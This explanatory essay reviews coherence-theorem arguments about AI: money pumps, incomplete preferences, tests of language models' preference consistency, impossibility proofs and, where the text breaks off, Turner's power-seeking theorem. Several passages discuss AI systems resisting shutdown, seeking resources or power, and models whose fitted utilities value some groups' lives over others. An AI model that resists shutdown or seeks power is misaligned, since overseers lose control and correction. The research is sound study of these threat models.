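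The rule had to be changed to handle gambles. An agent might give up a prize for a more attractive gamble, lose, and then be offered something slightly worse than the prize but better than what it has left. The original rule would make it refuse the offer. In the comments on his article, Thornley limits the rule to cases in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

The researcher John Wentworth suggested another rule, under which the agent trades only for something strictly better. This also blocks the dealer, but the agent can miss a gain. If it could trade A for B and then B for an improved version of A, it would refuse the first trade and never get the improvement.

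### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

The most thorough defence of the axioms is *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, which gives a money pump for each of the four. His arguments for the three axioms other than completeness assume that completeness holds, so they depend on his argument for it. Thornley summarises that argument in a footnote.

Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. Once the agent has traded A for B, A is out of reach. The agent has no preference between B and A-minus, so choosing A-minus can't be irrational. But the whole sequence of trades is irrational, because it leaves the agent with A-minus when the agent could have had A. Gustafsson also assumes that an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice, so the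 irrational choice must have been the first one, when the agent gave up A.

He derives from this a general requirement to keep A whenever the only alternative is a later choice between A-minus and B. He then uses that requirement to build a longer series of offers that forces an agent with incomplete preferences to make a losing choice at every step, whereas the first pump only allowed the agent to lose.

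Thornley's rule violates separability because it makes the agent's choice depend on an option that is no longer available. Gustafsson would call this irrational, but the argument about AI is a prediction, so it must assume that advanced AI will in fact ignore options it has turned down. That is hard to believe of a system that can remember those options and would lose money by ignoring them.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that Sami Petersen formalised this answer in 2023, with a rule for sequences of choices that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. In the paper's view, the existence of such rules also counts against separability as a principle of rationality. The paper adds that many decision theorists require only that an agent's preferences can be extended to a complete and coherent set, which is a much weaker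 condition.

### Replies from defenders of the argument

Some replies to Thornley concerned his title. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the cited theorems are real and relevant to coherent agents, even if their assumptions can fail. Thornley accepted that people may use the term "coherence theorem" more broadly, but under a broader definition the theorems no longer support the first premise. Habryka also thought completeness was reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system that lacks it. Thornley had not supplied one, so his argument shows that such a system is possible in principle, but not whether anyone would build one.

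Yudkowsky replied with a short proof sketch. It would establish transitivity through a cycle of trades in which the agent pays a penny each time. It would establish completeness by swapping any two goods that the agent couldn't compare, in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump. Together with the complete class theorem, these steps would give a coherence theorem. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule refuses the swap that completes the pump, and the penny cycle rules out only circular preferences, which is less than transitivity requires.

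Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but can't compare A with C. It might choose C over A, pay a cent to upgrade to B and another to upgrade to A, and end up with A but two cents poorer. An agent that foresaw these offers would choose A at once. Thornley at first assumed such foresight, but later wrote in the comments that the assumption might not be reasonable when making predictions about advanced AI, and conceded that there may be reason to expect transitive preferences after all. This gives less reason to expect complete preferences, because an agent with complete preferences can also end up with a worse option when it doesn't know which offers are coming.

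A stronger reply is that the rule works, but an agent that follows it and has given up A for B will from then on act as if it prefers B to A-minus. After enough varied choices, it would behave as though its preferences were complete. Thornley agrees, but says this might take a very long time or never happen. Another commenter suggested that an agent with incomplete but transitive preferences behaves like one that picks a utility function at random and then maximises it. If so, incompleteness alone would not make an AI system safe, since each of those functions might favour acquiring resources.

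Designers could still use incomplete preferences to make AI safer. Thornley's proposal, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapt, is an agent that pursues its task fully while it runs but has preferential gaps between futures in which it is shut down at different times. It would then have no reliable tendency to prevent or hasten its shutdown. If coherence theorems ruled out capable agents with such gaps, this approach would fail for capable systems, where it is most needed.

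### What counts as an outcome

Even if all four axioms hold, the conclusion may have little content. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021) restates the objection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, using the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. The twitching maximises expected utility if each complete history of the world has a utility of 1 when the creature makes exactly the twitches it in fact makes, and 0 otherwise. The fruit trader also maximises expected utility if going round the circle 33 times has a utility of 1 and anything else 0.

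*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if outcomes are whole histories. The choice of what counts as an outcome is therefore a bridging assumption, in the first section's sense. The axioms exclude some behaviour if outcomes are fruits and sums of money, and a real system may violate them. If outcomes are whole histories, no behaviour can refute the claim that the system maximises expected utility, but the claim no longer implies that it will seek resources or resist shutdown.

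Some of Thornley's critics argued that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour, so an agent that follows his rule counts as a maximiser if its behaviour fits some utility function. He replied with an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. We can expect it to stop making these trades if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of trades. Anyone who uses a coherence argument to predict behaviour must therefore say what the agent's preferences are about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that stronger conclusions usually need further assumptions, such as limits on which utility functions are allowed.

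### When consistency costs more than it saves

The second premise, that advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies, also depends on circumstances. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Adam Bales argued in 2023 that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. Suppose an inconsistency would lose a system three cents, but only one task in 10,000 exposes it. The average loss is 0.0003 cents per task. If checking for the inconsistency takes computing time worth 0.01 cents per task, the check costs about 33 times as much as it saves.

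Checking preferences for coherence may also take too much computation. An outcome described by 20 yes-or-no features has about a million versions, which form some 550 billion pairs. An agent can use a utility function to avoid comparing every pair, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that comply with the axioms.

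Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection. In his essay, he grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but suggests that people may be unable to see the remaining mistakes of a powerful machine intelligence. It would then make sense for us to treat the machine as coherent. This is a reasonable defence of expected utility as an approximation, although it assumes that the machine has already removed every inconsistency that people could notice.

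### A pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, defends the weaker claim that coherence can be informative without ruling out any behaviour, because it can make some behaviour more likely. An observer can always find a utility function that fits what a system does, but the system may still be in conflict with its own preferences. She gives the example of two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is more likely to drive off.

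In another example, a creature values a red ball at somewhere between 10 and 15 blue ones, with no fixed price. If it bought at 15 and sold at 10, it would lose 5 blue balls each time. Grace expects it to settle on a fixed price, such as 12, rather than come to want the exact sequence of trades it has made. It would then waste less and pursue its original aims more effectively. She concludes that coherence probably pushes creatures towards goal-directed behaviour.

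According to AI Impacts, this force can change an agent only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, faces a large enough chance of loss, wants to become coherent because of it, and can change its own preferences. A deployed language model can't normally change its own weights, so much of the pressure on it would have to come from its developers, who might have other priorities. Grace says nobody knows how strong the force is. She notes that people still make inconsistent choices in the experiment with the millions, despite hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, though machines may change much faster.

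### Applying the theorems to an AI system

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does justify one kind of prediction. If a system's preferences over a stated set of lotteries satisfy the theorem's axioms, a researcher can work out its utilities from some of its choices and use them to predict the rest. Researchers have to test empirically whether a system satisfies the axioms and whether it keeps doing so in new situations, and they have begun to do this with language models.

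A prediction about future systems also needs evidence about how they will come to satisfy the axioms. Levine offers two mechanisms. Competition may select against agents that others can exploit, and reinforcement learning trains agents with an explicit numerical reward. Both are plausible, but Levine's argument for the first concerns circular preferences, so it doesn't settle whether competition would also make preferences complete. On the second, Levine cautions that a trained agent often doesn't adopt the reward as its goal. Developers can also reward things other than the value of outcomes. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes ways to train a system to respect absolute constraints, and argues that coherence arguments fail for such systems because they assume a reward that depends only on the value of outcomes.

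Preferential gaps are testable too. An AI system has a gap between A and B if it chooses each half the time, still does so when A is made slightly better, and always chooses the better version of A over the original. One of Thornley's critics thought this pattern would be unnatural in an advanced AI, because such a system would reflect until it found a preference. Thornley expects that capable agents could show this pattern and still avoid every money pump for completeness. No representation theorem can settle this disagreement, but researchers could look for the pattern in today's models and check whether it becomes rarer as models become more capable.

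## Do language models act on the utilities fitted to their choices?

Researchers have begun to test whether language models' choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and some models come close. A utility function can then summarise those choices, but it may not predict what the model does in other situations. For example, a model could rank hundreds of outcomes consistently when asked to choose between them, yet write equally good essays no matter which outcome depends on the essay.

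### Checking the axioms on a model's own answers

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) argues that representation theorems are useful for testing AI systems because they are "if and only if" statements. A researcher can check the axioms using only the model's answers, without correct answers or human ratings. If the answers satisfy the axioms, no further analysis of them can show that they are irrational by the theorem's standard, although answers to new questions might reveal irrationality.

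One of these tests concerns probabilities. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities is consistent if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book against it, meaning a combination of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 50% in Boston, 40% in New York, 30% in both cities and 70% in at least one. Any three of these probabilities are consistent with each other, but all four are not, because the first three imply a 60% chance of rain in at least one city.

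Tickets that each pay $1 if a given event happens can turn this into a Dutch book. The model should be willing to buy or sell each ticket at a price equal to its stated probability for the event. A bettor buys the Boston and New York tickets from the model for $0.90 in total and sells it the "both" and "at least one" tickets for $1.00. If it rains in neither city, no ticket pays. If it rains in one city, each side collects $1, and if it rains in both, each side collects $2. The payouts always cancel, so the model loses 10 cents in every case.

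Andrews measures the inconsistency by the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per dollar of stakes:

L(p) = max over b of [ min over ω of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ) ], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the bettor's stake on it, negative for a bet against the event. The term 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if event i happens in state of the world ω and 0 otherwise. In the example, the best plan puts a quarter of the stakes on each ticket, and L is 0.025. L is zero exactly when the probabilities are consistent.

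For preferences, Andrews uses a theorem by Sydney Afriat about spending a budget. Suppose a model has $10. When apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, it buys four apples and two pears. When the prices are swapped, it buys two apples and four pears. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8. No utility function that values extra fruit can explain both purchases. Afriat proved that if a set of purchases contains no contradiction of this kind, including contradictions across a longer chain of purchases, some utility function explains them all.

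A common index of consistency is 1 for perfectly consistent purchases and would be 0.8 in this example, because the rejected basket cost 80% of the budget. According to Andrews, a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues found averages above 0.997 for GPT-3.5. But the study used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, which left fewer opportunities for inconsistent choices.

Passing these tests does not show that a model satisfies every axiom. Some axioms, such as continuity, have no consequences for a finite list of options, so no set of answers can violate them. A model can also be perfectly consistent and still have a terrible objective.

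### How consistent are the choices?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that language models have coherent preferences. They tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because a model might favour an option for its position, they asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers.

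They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

P(x ≻ y) is the probability of choosing x over y, μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time.

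The fit improved as models became larger. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its outcomes.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Models that reasoned before answering complied more often than models that answered at once, which often failed even basic requirements. When probabilities were stated, one small reasoning model, Qwen3, almost always chose the option with the higher expected value. But it tended to prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, even though the two were designed to have the same expected value. Savage's theory of expected utility, which covers unknown probabilities, rules out this pattern.

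Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a stricter test in *Incoherent Values?* and got less favourable results. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika's list and prepared seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They then asked models to choose between every version and 30 other statements, 20 times each. A consistent model should choose a more attractive version at least as often as a less attractive one. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences met this condition, and the best model reached 80.1%. The models did recognise which versions were more attractive, since they chose the better one in 97.3% of direct comparisons between two versions.

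Ajayi and colleagues also doubt that consistency grows with model size. GPT-5.4 mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4, both without reasoning (54.1% to 41.3%) and with it (74.3% to 58.6%). They caution that the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Reasoning raised the score in five of the six models they tested both ways.

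In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked six models for amounts of money instead of choices. The models read a description of a customer's preferences and estimated the most the customer would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In other prompts, the models were given two items with listed prices and estimated how much one price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them.

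Suppose a model estimates that the customer would pay up to $400 for flight A and $300 for flight B. If A costs $350 and B costs $280, the customer gains $50 from A and $20 from B, so B would have to be $30 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model answers $80 when asked how much cheaper B would have to be, no single set of dollar values can explain its answers. Ford and colleagues found large disagreements of this kind. They averaged repeated answers to each question, so random variation doesn't explain them.

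### Why the tests give different results

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the tests differ in difficulty. A sequence of seven versions has six steps, and a model fails the sequence if there is a drop at any of them. A model that gets each step right 92% of the time, independently, passes only 61% of sequences. Neighbouring versions are also similar, while three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 are probably far apart and easy to rank. Even in Ajayi's data, choices mostly followed the intended order. A simple statistical model that used the versions' positions scored 91.8% at predicting held-out choices (on a measure where guessing gives 50%), compared with 66.4% when the team shuffled the positions.

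Tests also differ in whether they measure the order of preferences or their strength. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments that differed in return and risk. The models ranked the investments consistently and almost never chose one that was plainly worse. But changing an option's position, or adding a clearly inferior third option, could change how strongly a model favoured one investment over another. Ford's test requires the strengths to agree, in dollars, across two types of question, so a model can rank the items consistently and still fail it.

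The format of a question can also hide inconsistency. If a model always answers "A", it will choose each outcome half the time when researchers pool its answers across both orders of the options, which makes it look indifferent. Buchanan and Foster count this behaviour as a failure. Mazeika and colleagues also treated more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but an agent with preferential gaps would have to pick a letter too.

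Researchers also differ in whose preferences they ask about. Mazeika asks for the model's own, while Ford asks about a customer's. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each set of questions and testing consistency only within that role. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Rozen and colleagues had already found that the apparent consistency of a model's values depends strongly on how researchers elicit them.

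Mazeika's team calculated from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The difference between order and strength matters here because this exchange rate is a point of indifference, and Buchanan and Foster found that presentation affects a model's choices mainly near such points. If the same is true of choices about lives, the figure of ten is much less certain than the direction of the preference.

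### Offering a model what it prefers

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether fitted utilities predict how well a model works. They used seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and four groups of outcomes. Three groups involved saving people of different religions, people from different countries, or animals of different species, and the fourth contained political policies. They fitted utilities for each model and group using Mazeika's method. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%.

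The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. For every comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

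If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, the texts written for high-utility outcomes should have won clearly more than half of the comparisons. They won 51.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage.

Zhou and Ackerman also changed other parts of the prompt, with the following results. The percentages leave out ties.

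| Texts compared | Share won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Direct appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Prompt calling the model "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Without the appeals for effort, the result for utilities would be hard to interpret. Even if the promised outcomes mattered to the models, the result could be near 50% because the models were already writing as well as they could, or because the judges couldn't recognise better work. But the same models wrote better texts when the prompt urged them to, and the judges noticed in 25 of the 28 combinations. The appeals also changed measurable features of the texts. Incident reports, for example, became about 66 words longer and had more concrete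 plans for preventing a repeat. High-utility outcomes had no reliable effect on such features.

Developers train models to follow instructions, including appeals for effort, so a response to such an appeal shows that quality can change, but not that a promised outcome can change it. The harmful outcomes are a closer comparison because the prompt presents them as consequences of winning. Models wrote worse texts for them, so what a sponsor will fund can sometimes affect quality in the competition format. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the effect may come from that training rather than from the preferences that the fitted utilities measure.

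Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. Larger differences in utility did not reliably lead to more wins, although the 10% of pairs with the largest differences had the highest win rate, 57.3%. Turning on reasoning for the essays did not change the result. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test with objectively correct answers, models solved 57.7% of problems when the incentive was a high-utility outcome, 59.5% when it was a low-utility one and 57.3% with no incentive.

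The experiment could still have missed a small effect. Only 3,865 of the 8,400 comparisons between high- and low-utility outcomes had a winner, and the rest were ties. At the top of the 95% interval, high-utility texts would win about 3 more of every 100 comparisons than they lost, counting ties. An effect of that size would hardly matter for one essay, but it could add up over millions of tasks. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most capable models because of their cost, and they acknowledge that preferences might affect behaviour in settings they didn't test.

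### Behaviour that preferences do predict

Other experiments have found links between preferences and behaviour. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) measured models' preferences between entities and tested whether these preferences affected later behaviour when the models weren't told to act on them. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

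There is also some evidence of an effect on effort. In an experiment described in *Value Leakage* (2026), models had to send money to a recipient with a tool that always returned an error, and the researchers counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Every model made more attempts for some recipients than for others, and the number of attempts was correlated with how much the model said it liked a donation to that recipient. This result may differ from Zhou and Ackerman's because the recipient was part of the task here, whereas the outcome in the writing competition had nothing to do with the text.

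A utility function can also predict well when researchers fit it to the kind of decision they want to predict. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models medical cases and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They separately asked for the probability of illness, then worked out which penalties best explained the decisions. For example, if the penalty for a missed illness is four times the penalty for a false alarm and deferring is not an option, a model should diagnose the illness whenever it puts the probability of illness above 20%.

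The fitted costs described the models' actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. The models were fairly consistent, but they could not accurately report the costs their decisions implied, and they had trouble adopting different costs when prompted to. Asking a model what it values is therefore a poor substitute for observing its decisions, at least in these medical tasks.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared the two approaches in games where individual and group interests conflict, such as one where players decide how much to contribute to a public good. Preferences measured with standard economic questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict how models played. A description fitted to a model's play in one game helped predict its play in others, but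 this description includes habits such as repeating the previous move and ignoring later rounds, so some of its success may have little to do with preferences.

### What a good fit supports

Zhou and Ackerman tested the fitted utilities on held-out pairs of outcomes, but they used the same format for every question and drew every pair from the same list. Their accuracy of 94.4% is therefore good evidence about choices between other pairs on that list, presented in that format. Using the utilities to predict how hard a model will work, or what it will do as an agent, requires a further bridging assumption that choices in a questionnaire reflect something that also guides other behaviour. The representation theorem does not support this assumption, which failed in the writing tasks.

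Mazeika and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that language models act on their fitted utilities. First, they could predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activity while it processed the outcome, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. This suggests that the ranking has some internal basis, but a network can contain information that doesn't affect its behavior in another task. Second, they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is direct evidence that fitted utilities predict answers outside the "A" or "B" format, although the models were still choosing between outcomes.

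The null result on essay quality gives little reassurance about uses of AI that resemble the questionnaire. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a plain-language account of Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, reports that the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more highly than Christians. An agency that uses a model to decide which patients or regions get help first would be asking it for comparisons much like those in the experiment. The fitted utilities are a good reason to test such a system for bias before anyone relies on it.

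## Do proofs about all possible tasks or goals apply to trained systems?

Some well-known proofs about AI cover every possible task, or give every possible goal the same weight. People cite them to argue that no feasible amount of training can produce human-like intelligence, or that capable agents will resist being shut down. But developers choose what to train on, and training favours some results over others, so what is true of most tasks or goals may not be true of the few that matter for a real system.

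The no-free-lunch theorem is a simple example. Suppose a program has to learn an unknown rule that gives 0 or 1 for each of the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. There are 16 such rules. Its training data shows that 00 gives 0 and 01 gives 1, which leaves four possible rules.

| Input | 1 only for 01 | Copy the second digit | 1 if the digits differ | 1 if either digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 (seen) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
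| 01 (seen) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 (unseen) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 (unseen) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Whatever the program predicts for the two unseen inputs, it gets one of them right on average across the four rules, which is no better than tossing a coin. More generally, David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if all possible rules count equally, every learning method does equally well on unseen inputs.

Now suppose that the rules people care about always depend on a single digit. Only "copy the second digit" fits, and a program that prefers such rules gets both unseen inputs right. Such a preference is called an inductive bias. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) gives the example of convolutional networks, whose structure suits natural images. So anyone who uses the no-free-lunch theorem to predict that a method will fail on real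 data needs evidence that the method's bias doesn't suit those data.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a much more ambitious proof. It concludes that building a system with human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n. For example, when n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ, which grows faster than any fixed power of n, is about 10³⁰.

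The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method and has perfect samples of situations paired with human behaviour. She wants a program A, no larger than some limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, but no faster than a fixed power of 1/n. This is a very low standard. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and A only has to do slightly better. Dr. Ingenia also doesn't have to find such a program every time.

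The proof relies on a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The task is to determine, from samples of inputs labelled 0 or 1, whether a small, fast program predicts every label or no small program does more than negligibly better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. We could give it Hirahara's samples, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on new samples. We would repeat this several times and check whether the best program beat chance. If it did, a perfect program must exist. Otherwise, there is probably none. This would solve Hirahara's problem efficiently, which is impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

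In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) objects to the step in which the method receives Hirahara's samples. Dr. Ingenia needed a method that learns human behaviour, but this step needs one that learns from any data a fast program could generate. A method could learn human behaviour without being able to do that. The proof therefore shows only that some efficiently generated patterns cannot be learned efficiently, which computer scientists already believed. Guerzhoy points out that even this result depends on standard but unproved assumptions, such as P ≠ NP.

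The same proof would work if we replaced human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that networks have learned to classify. It would even show that telling dark images from bright ones is intractable, so something must be wrong with it.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that their result is a lower bound on the real difficulty, because Dr. Ingenia's perfect data and free choice of method make her task easier than a real engineer's. Those two idealisations do make it easier, but allowing any possible data makes it harder, and nobody has shown that her task is easier overall.

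One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour includes patterns as hard to learn as any. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. With pen and paper they can do much more, but they also write down intermediate steps, which may make the pattern easier to learn. A model might also imitate people well without learning the hardest patterns. *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), a blog post by a complexity theorist, describes how learned models treat data as random if they can't compute the pattern behind it. A model that did this with encrypted messages could still hold an ordinary conversation.

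Language models already predict human text far better than chance, so they pass something like Dr. Ingenia's test for the texts people have tried. Van Rooij and colleagues expect such successes, saying that the problem may be solvable for very simple situations and that AI systems look human-like only until researchers test them rigorously. But a result about growth with n doesn't show how large n has to be before learning becomes infeasible. To support their prediction, researchers would need to measure how much data real networks need to imitate people as situations become more complex, and show that this amount grows exponentially.

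Guerzhoy also argues from evolution. If no physical process could tractably produce beings with human-level language, then our existence would be an exponentially unlikely accident, unless P = NP. This is a good reason to doubt that human-level intelligence is intractable for every process. But evolution had billions of years and an entire planet, so we can infer little from its success about how fast engineers can succeed. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that engineers will succeed.

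Other impossibility claims rely less on complexity theory. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that human-level general AI is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no obtainable model can capture. The weather is also a complex system, yet imperfect models forecast it usefully several days ahead. The argument therefore needs evidence of how accurate a model must be to act intelligently, and evidence that this accuracy is unattainable.

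### Does a fixed amount of computation per token set a limit?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, derive a limit on language models from how they work. With an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, a standard transformer compares every token with every other, which takes about N²·d operations. The number of operations depends on the length of the prompt, not the difficulty of the question. They conclude that a model or agent will unavoidably give false answers if a prompt contains a task that takes on the order of n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N. They add that for many such tasks, one agent can't reliably check another's work.

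The formula describes how the number of operations grows, but it is a poor estimate of that number. Sikka and Sikka measured 109 billion operations when Llama-3.2-3B processed a 17-token prompt. The model's d is 3,072, so N²·d is about 890,000, or 1/123,000 of the measured number. For short prompts, most of the operations come from multiplying by the model's 3.2 billion parameters, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

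The proof uses the time hierarchy theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, which says that more time always lets a computer solve some additional problems. This shows that some problems exceed the limit, but not that a particular task does, and several of the examples in *Hallucination Stations* don't. One is to find the number of strings of length k that can be made from n tokens. Listing the strings takes about nᵏ steps, but calculating the number nᵏ takes only a few multiplications. Another is to multiply two n × n matrices, which takes n³ steps by the usual method. A prompt containing both matrices has a length N of at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³.

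Sikka and Sikka's example about checking work is the travelling salesperson problem, in which someone claims to have found the shortest route through 20 cities. They calculate that, without shortcuts, checking the claim means comparing the route with about 10¹⁷ others. A standard algorithm from 1962 finds the shortest route in roughly 420 million steps (20² × 2²⁰), far fewer than the operations the small Llama model used to read 17 tokens. The time still grows exponentially with the number of cities, so some larger cases are infeasible for ordinary programs too.

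Reasoning steps make a larger difference. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it answers at once, it can do only a fixed number of calculations one after another. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place transformers used this way within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. When a model writes out intermediate steps, it does another round of computation for each new token and can use what it has already written.

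*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested this on a task similar to following five objects through a series of shuffles. Without intermediate steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the same as guessing at random among five answers. Models that wrote out the partial results did far better.

Theorists have also worked out how many steps a model needs. If CoT(r) is the class of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with about r reasoning steps, and TIME(t) is the class that an ordinary computer model can solve in about t steps, then

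TIME(r) ⊆ CoT(r) ⊆ TIME(r² + n²)

up to logarithmic factors on the right, where n is the length of the input. This is how *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) states the earlier result. The left half means that a problem that takes n³ steps is within reach of a transformer that writes about n³ tokens. The right half is a real limit. A problem that truly needs n³ steps requires at least about n^1.5 reasoning tokens, or a million for an input of 10,000 tokens, leaving constant factors aside. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that with a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, but notes that running a large model for that long is probably impractical.

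The gap between a proof and a trained system affects these optimistic results too. The theorems show that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training will find it. They also assume that every step is correct, but an error rate of 0.01% per step would spoil most runs of 10,000 steps unless the model could find and correct its mistakes.

Sikka and Sikka doubted that reasoning models escape the limit they describe, because each step still has the same complexity and the number of reasoning tokens is too small for many tasks. In their first reason, they don't account for many small steps adding up to a large computation. Their second reason is correct for some tasks. They cite an Apple study in which reasoning models failed at larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and listing them would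 exceed most models' output limits.

However, a short program can print all of these moves, and a model with access to a computer can write and run it. The computer then does the work, so computation per token no longer limits the result. Sikka and Sikka accept that several language models working together can do more than one model can alone. But copies of one model taking turns do the same calculations as a single model that runs repeatedly, which is how an agent works. Nobody could have used a theorem about single steps to predict or rule out the mathematical results of OpenAI's recent models, which reason at length. To establish a useful limit, researchers would need to measure how a trained model's accuracy changes with the length of the task when it has the reasoning budget and tools that people actually give it.

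### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Other proofs concern what an agent will want. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wanted to test mathematically whether intelligent agents tend to seek power whatever their goals are. They studied agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a reward in each. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

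Suppose an agent can go left, where it shuts down and stays in state A forever, or right, where it can choose to stay forever in B or C. We can assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states, one each, in six ways.

| Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |
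| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |

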